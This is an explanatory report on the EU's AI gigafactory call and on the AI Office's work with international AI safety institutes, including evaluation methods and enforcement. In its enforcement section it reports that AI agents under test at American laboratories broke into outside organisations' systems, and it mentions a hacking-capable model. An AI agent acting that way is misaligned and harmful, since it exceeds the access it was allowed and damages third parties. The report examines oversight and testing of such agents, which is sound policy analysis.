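In Paris the Commission planned four gigafactories under InvestAI, each with about 100,000 of the latest AI chips. The EU first had to change its law on EuroHPC, whose mandate did not cover them. In November 2025 a note from the Council of the EU (2025) clarified how member states could use leftover money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund and regional funds to fund the gigafactories. The Council approved the wider mandate in January 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *EU Council paves way for the creation of AI gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC JU opened the competition on 30 July, having at one stage planned to do so in "February 2026 or later".

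By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites, four smaller and three larger. Von der Leyen said at a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November 2026 that Europe planned seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). The average cost per site has therefore fallen from €5 billion to about €4.3 billion.

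| | Plan of February 2025 | Call of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | Up to 7 |
| Total investment | €20 billion | About €30 billion |
| Average per site | €5 billion | About €4.3 billion |
| Chips per site at full size | About 100,000 | At least 75,000 (four sites) or 100,000 (three sites) |
| Average investment per chip | About €50,000 | About €50,000 |
| Main form of public support | Grants and equity | Advance purchase of computing time |

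The new sites cost less on average because four of them are smaller, but the cost per chip is about the same as in the old plan. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives chip numbers for the new sites that total about 600,000, against 400,000 in the old plan. Dividing the investment by the number of chips gives roughly €50,000 per chip in both cases, including buildings and power supply.

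They will also start well below full size. Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, reported 25,000 to 75,000 chips for the smaller sites and 40,000 to 100,000 for the larger ones. The lower numbers appear to describe the first phase of building, since ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* mentions a tripling of capacity in the second. If so, the seven sites would open with about 220,000 chips in total, little more than half of what the Commission had planned for four.

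The public money also comes in two phases. Each smaller site can receive up to €100 million from the EU in the first phase and €400 million in the second, according to the documentation centre CDE Almería. A larger site can receive up to €200 million and €800 million. If all seven sites go ahead, the EU will pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Member states have to match this, which brings public funding to €10 billion. The Commission expects private investors to supply the other €20 billion.

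Only the first €1 billion from the EU is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The firm EU commitment is about 3 per cent of the €30 billion, or nearly 7 per cent with the states' matching money. In Paris, von der Leyen said public spending on AI factories would unlock more than ten times as much private investment, but the Commission expects only twice as much for the gigafactories.

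The form of support has also changed. Private consortia will pay for the buildings and chips, and public authorities will commit in advance to buying computing time once a site is running. The EU's share is limited to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public sector as an "anchor customer" that reduces the risk for investors. This official answer to complaints about the small public share has some merit, because taxpayers pay for computing time rather than a half-finished building, and a guaranteed customer makes it easier for a consortium to borrow. But the arrangement has little in common with CERN, which governments fund and run together for research.

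Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, made the more basic objection that the rules also allow large foreign cloud companies to be anchor customers. The services these companies sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. The plan is partly meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, which provide more than 80 per cent of its key digital products and services, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Yet the customers most able to fill a gigafactory's capacity are likely to include the American companies that already dominate the European cloud market. Bidders must show how they would attract more European users over time, but this requirement helps only if they succeed.

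The chips will also be American, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*. The Commission has signed letters of intent for them with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) reports that the Commission tightened the technical requirements in November 2026, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products. No European chip of comparable performance was available, so the realistic alternative was to wait. The EU will own or control more of the computing centres on its territory but still depend on American suppliers for the chips.

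The competition is also behind schedule. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little, because consortia usually submit at the last moment, but the later extensions are more informative. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU (2026) gave bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027, so that member states could complete their budget procedures and commit their share. At the end of November, the deadline for the larger sites moved to 30 December to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026).

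In September 2025 von der Leyen had called the private sector's response "overwhelming", though companies had only made non-binding expressions of interest. Several have since formed serious consortia. Spain's includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing, and it is competing for one of the larger sites. Germany, Greece, Italy and Portugal are also backing bids for the larger sites, so at least two of the five countries will miss out unless some of them share a site.

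In Dublin, von der Leyen said that Europe would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty overall, two and a half times the sum she had announced in Paris. By the end of November the Commission had also received a "blueprint" for closing the gap with the United States and China, which NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reported with the same figure. In early December 2026 the Commission had not chosen any gigafactory sites and still planned to pick the winners in early 2027. The gigafactories are expected to begin operating within 18 months of selection, so the last of them should open in the second half of 2028 if the timetable holds.

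## The AI Office in the international network of institutes, 2024 to 2026

The AI Office began working with foreign institutes seven months before the Paris summit. On 11 July 2024, less than a month after the Office's new structure took effect, Lucilla Sioli and Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, led a technical dialogue in Washington. The US institute belonged to NIST, the American standards agency. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* lists three main topics: watermarking (marking content as AI-generated), government computing infrastructure, and AI for societal good, chiefly weather modelling.

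The two governments had set up the dialogue to develop evaluation tools for AI models together, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In July, Sioli and Kelly followed a more cautious agenda. They discussed key risks, but also weather models, which raise few of the difficulties of testing a frontier model, such as deciding who may see a company's confidential results. Both sides repeated the ambition, declared in Seoul, to build an international network.

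In November 2024, Roberto Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, and Joseph Leong, the senior official at Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), signed an arrangement that dealt directly with testing. Margrethe Vestager, who was about to leave office, and the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo exchanged the document at a meeting, according to MDDI's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024). The two sides agreed to evaluate general-purpose models jointly, develop benchmarks, and cooperate on standards and safety research. In the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024), Vestager said she looked forward to seeing the results. The Office's partner in Singapore was a university centre that the government had designated as its institute, which shows how much these bodies differ.

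### The launch in San Francisco

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, which chaired the network. Germany and Italy had backed the Seoul Statement of Intent but did not get seats. France is the only EU country with its own seat, so the other 26 take part only through the AI Office.

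The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices". The second phrase covers the AI Office. The statement also calls all members "technical organisations", but this only partly described the AI Office, which would soon enforce a law. The members planned to work together on research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each of the four plans contains the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so members can choose what to share.

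The meeting had three tracks. The first dealt with synthetic content, such as fake images and AI-generated abuse material. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on it, but NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) does not list the EU among the funders.

The second track covered testing. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had run a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages and its tendency to make things up when it should rely on a supplied text. The pilot showed that small differences in method could affect the results. Two institutes could therefore disagree about a model only because they had set up their tests differently, which would complicate any plan to share results.

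The AI Office contributed most to the third track, on risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024), the Office and Britain coordinated a joint statement saying that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, open to many stakeholders, repeated over time and reproducible. Most of these qualities are uncontroversial and do little to settle how to assess a model. Reproducibility is more demanding, because an institute has to describe its methods in enough detail for others to repeat them.

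### Testing agents, and a new name

The network held its second joint testing exercise in Paris in February 2025 and published the results of its third at a meeting in Vancouver that July. This time the members tested agents, AI programs that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. One strand covered leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and the other cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reported that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the agent evaluations for the cybersecurity strand.

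The exercise examined testing methods as much as the agents themselves. Members pooled technical and language skills, and again found that small changes in the design of an evaluation can significantly change the result. This problem is worse for agents. A chatbot test can consist of questions with known answers, but an agent takes many steps, and its success may depend on which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and when the tester stops the run. Partner institutes therefore learn very little from a success rate alone. The exercise was also useful practice for the Office, which would later have to defend its own evaluations against companies with much larger technical teams.

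In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed, and Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the pace of AI development and the network's long-term priorities. The new name more accurately describes what the members had been doing, but it no longer mentions safety, the reason they had come together.

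Two documents followed in 2026. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what the network's members agreed on and what they did not. The members agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and check records of the model's behaviour for errors. They had not settled how much evaluators should publish, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability might help someone to reproduce it. They also had no agreed way to test whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. This lack of an agreed way to test systems matters to the AI Office, whose oversight has extended to many of them since the Digital Omnibus.

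The network completed its first best-practice guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers from outside the company that built the model. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, record-keeping, and elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can really do. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published a paper on one of February's open questions. The French paper, on testing with limited resources, recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then starting with tests that need few resources and running more thorough ones only if those find something.

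The guide is voluntary, but the AI Office is better placed than most members to give it practical effect, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to use test protocols that reflect the state of the art. If the Office treats the network's guidance as evidence of the state of the art, the guide could influence how American companies test their models.

### Institute and regulator

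CSIS raised this possibility before the network's first meeting, arguing that the United States would benefit from "having a seat at the same table" as the Office, which was organising a code of practice for developers that were almost all American. The Office might use the network's methods in the code, so American experts could influence EU rules by helping to develop those methods. On this view, the Office's regulatory role makes it a more attractive partner for the United States.

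The AI Office's legal powers also give it access that the other institutes have to negotiate. Kelly told CSIS in 2024 that all the leading frontier developers had committed to working with the US institute on tests, but those commitments were voluntary, whereas the Office can now fine a company that refuses access.

The Seoul texts had already raised the argument against combining the two roles, which is that companies may confide less in an institute that exchanges information with a regulator. If the British institute found a serious flaw in an unreleased model, it would therefore have a good reason not to tell the AI Office, and the network's mission statement allows it to withhold the information. Companies that deal with the Office directly may likewise let their lawyers decide how much to disclose.

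Sioli answered that regulation and trust can support each other. In CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025), she said that companies that sign the code of practice show willingness to comply, and that "there is a certain trust that goes in both directions". The code works like a checklist for her officials, and companies that choose another way to comply should expect more questions. More than 25 companies had signed by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

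The Office also meets the signatories in a taskforce, where they can discuss difficult points before these turn into cases. In July 2026 they discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer may consider loosening its own safeguards if competitors release unsafe models. The Office told the companies that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Companies benefit from hearing this from the regulator in advance, whereas an institute without legal powers could only have offered an opinion.

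There is little evidence so far that the double role has hurt the network. But the Office helped run the cybersecurity tests a year before it could fine anyone, and most of the network's work concerns methods, which members can share without revealing company secrets. The objection is most serious for findings about unreleased models, where early warning would also be most valuable. Even for those findings, splitting the Office in two would not help much, because a separate EU institute would still have to decide what to tell the regulator.

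### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain about its developer, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter. The Commission may also interview a company's staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

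Published figures for the staff who do this work count different things. Days before the powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. In late September, the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). These are probably the same unit, and the difference is probably due to a few recruits or rounding. The third figure, 38, refers to additional people for the AI Office and comes from an Associated Press report, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). If all 38 had joined the safety unit at once, it would have had more than 70 people by September, so most of them had either not started or gone to other units.

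All of these numbers are small for the job. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise its enforcement staff to 160 by 2030, and predicts that a team of 36 will act mainly on complaints. Henna Virkkunen unintentionally supported the think tanks' case in October when she said that some models had become so powerful that they were increasingly hard to evaluate, and that proper testing took highly qualified specialists and enough time (InternetUA's *Євросоюз хоче суворіших правил для штучного інтелекту* (2026)).

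The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That summer, AI agents under test at American laboratories had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. Virkkunen did not name the developers at first, but in October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests for information. The Office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report. This is the best evidence yet for giving an institute legal powers, because a voluntary body could only have asked again.

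It is less certain whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The New York Times described them as a murky area, because the law generally exempts testing that a company does before releasing a model. In The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026), Virkkunen disagreed that the law had a problem and called the EU's rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The last question may be the safest legally, since a developer's risk management also applies to models already on the market.

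Axel Voss, the German MEP who had objected to the withdrawal of the AI liability directive, said in a Politico podcast that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI and that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. His criticism carried some weight because he belongs to the same party as Ursula von der Leyen.

On 11 September, before Voss spoke, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. But Regnier and Virkkunen were defending the law, while Voss was complaining about how the Commission used it. A better defence is that the Office normally has to request information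 before it may evaluate a model, so requests were the natural place to start. That defence will weaken if the Commission is still only asking questions next year. In an open letter that autumn, civil society groups, researchers and two MEPs urged EU leaders to make sure that evaluations and, if necessary, fines follow.

Sioli still headed the Office in spring 2026, when the European Parliament invited her to a hearing on Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities (The EU AI Act Newsletter).

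### The push for an international agreement

The incidents also changed what the Commission wanted from other governments. In September 2026 von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Nineteen months earlier, she had told the Paris summit that the AI race was far from over.

That month she also signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal by the leaders of Norway and Finland. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help to verify compliance and bring states together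 when models cross agreed capability thresholds. Ministers in Seoul had promised proposals on such thresholds more than two years earlier.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed by 22 September, but that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. The absence of the United States and China is the most damaging, because their companies build most of the models that the institution would monitor. The network of institutes is also split, with Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore on Finland's list of signatories and the other five members absent from it. The network's members can agree on how to test a model, but they are still far from agreeing on who should act on the result.

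Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. The US government objects that international regulation would hold back innovation, and President Donald Trump has called AI's existential risks a "hoax". Virkkunen replied, in a speech that Uuk's October newsletter summarised, that good regulation creates the trust that innovation depends on. She also asked national AI safety organisations to work together more closely. In her October interview she predicted that countries now unwilling to regulate AI would change their position fairly soon, because competition was pushing companies to release products without enough testing.

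This argument about competition explains why governments need a common rule, since a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. But it also gives each government a reason to wait for the others. The Commission is under this pressure too. By late September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten the EU's rules, partly because doing so might hurt the EU if other countries did not follow.

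The EU renewed its efforts in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with the new Congress but warned that it would take time. Congress could pass testing rules for American companies, but the EU would still have to negotiate any international agreement with Trump's administration.
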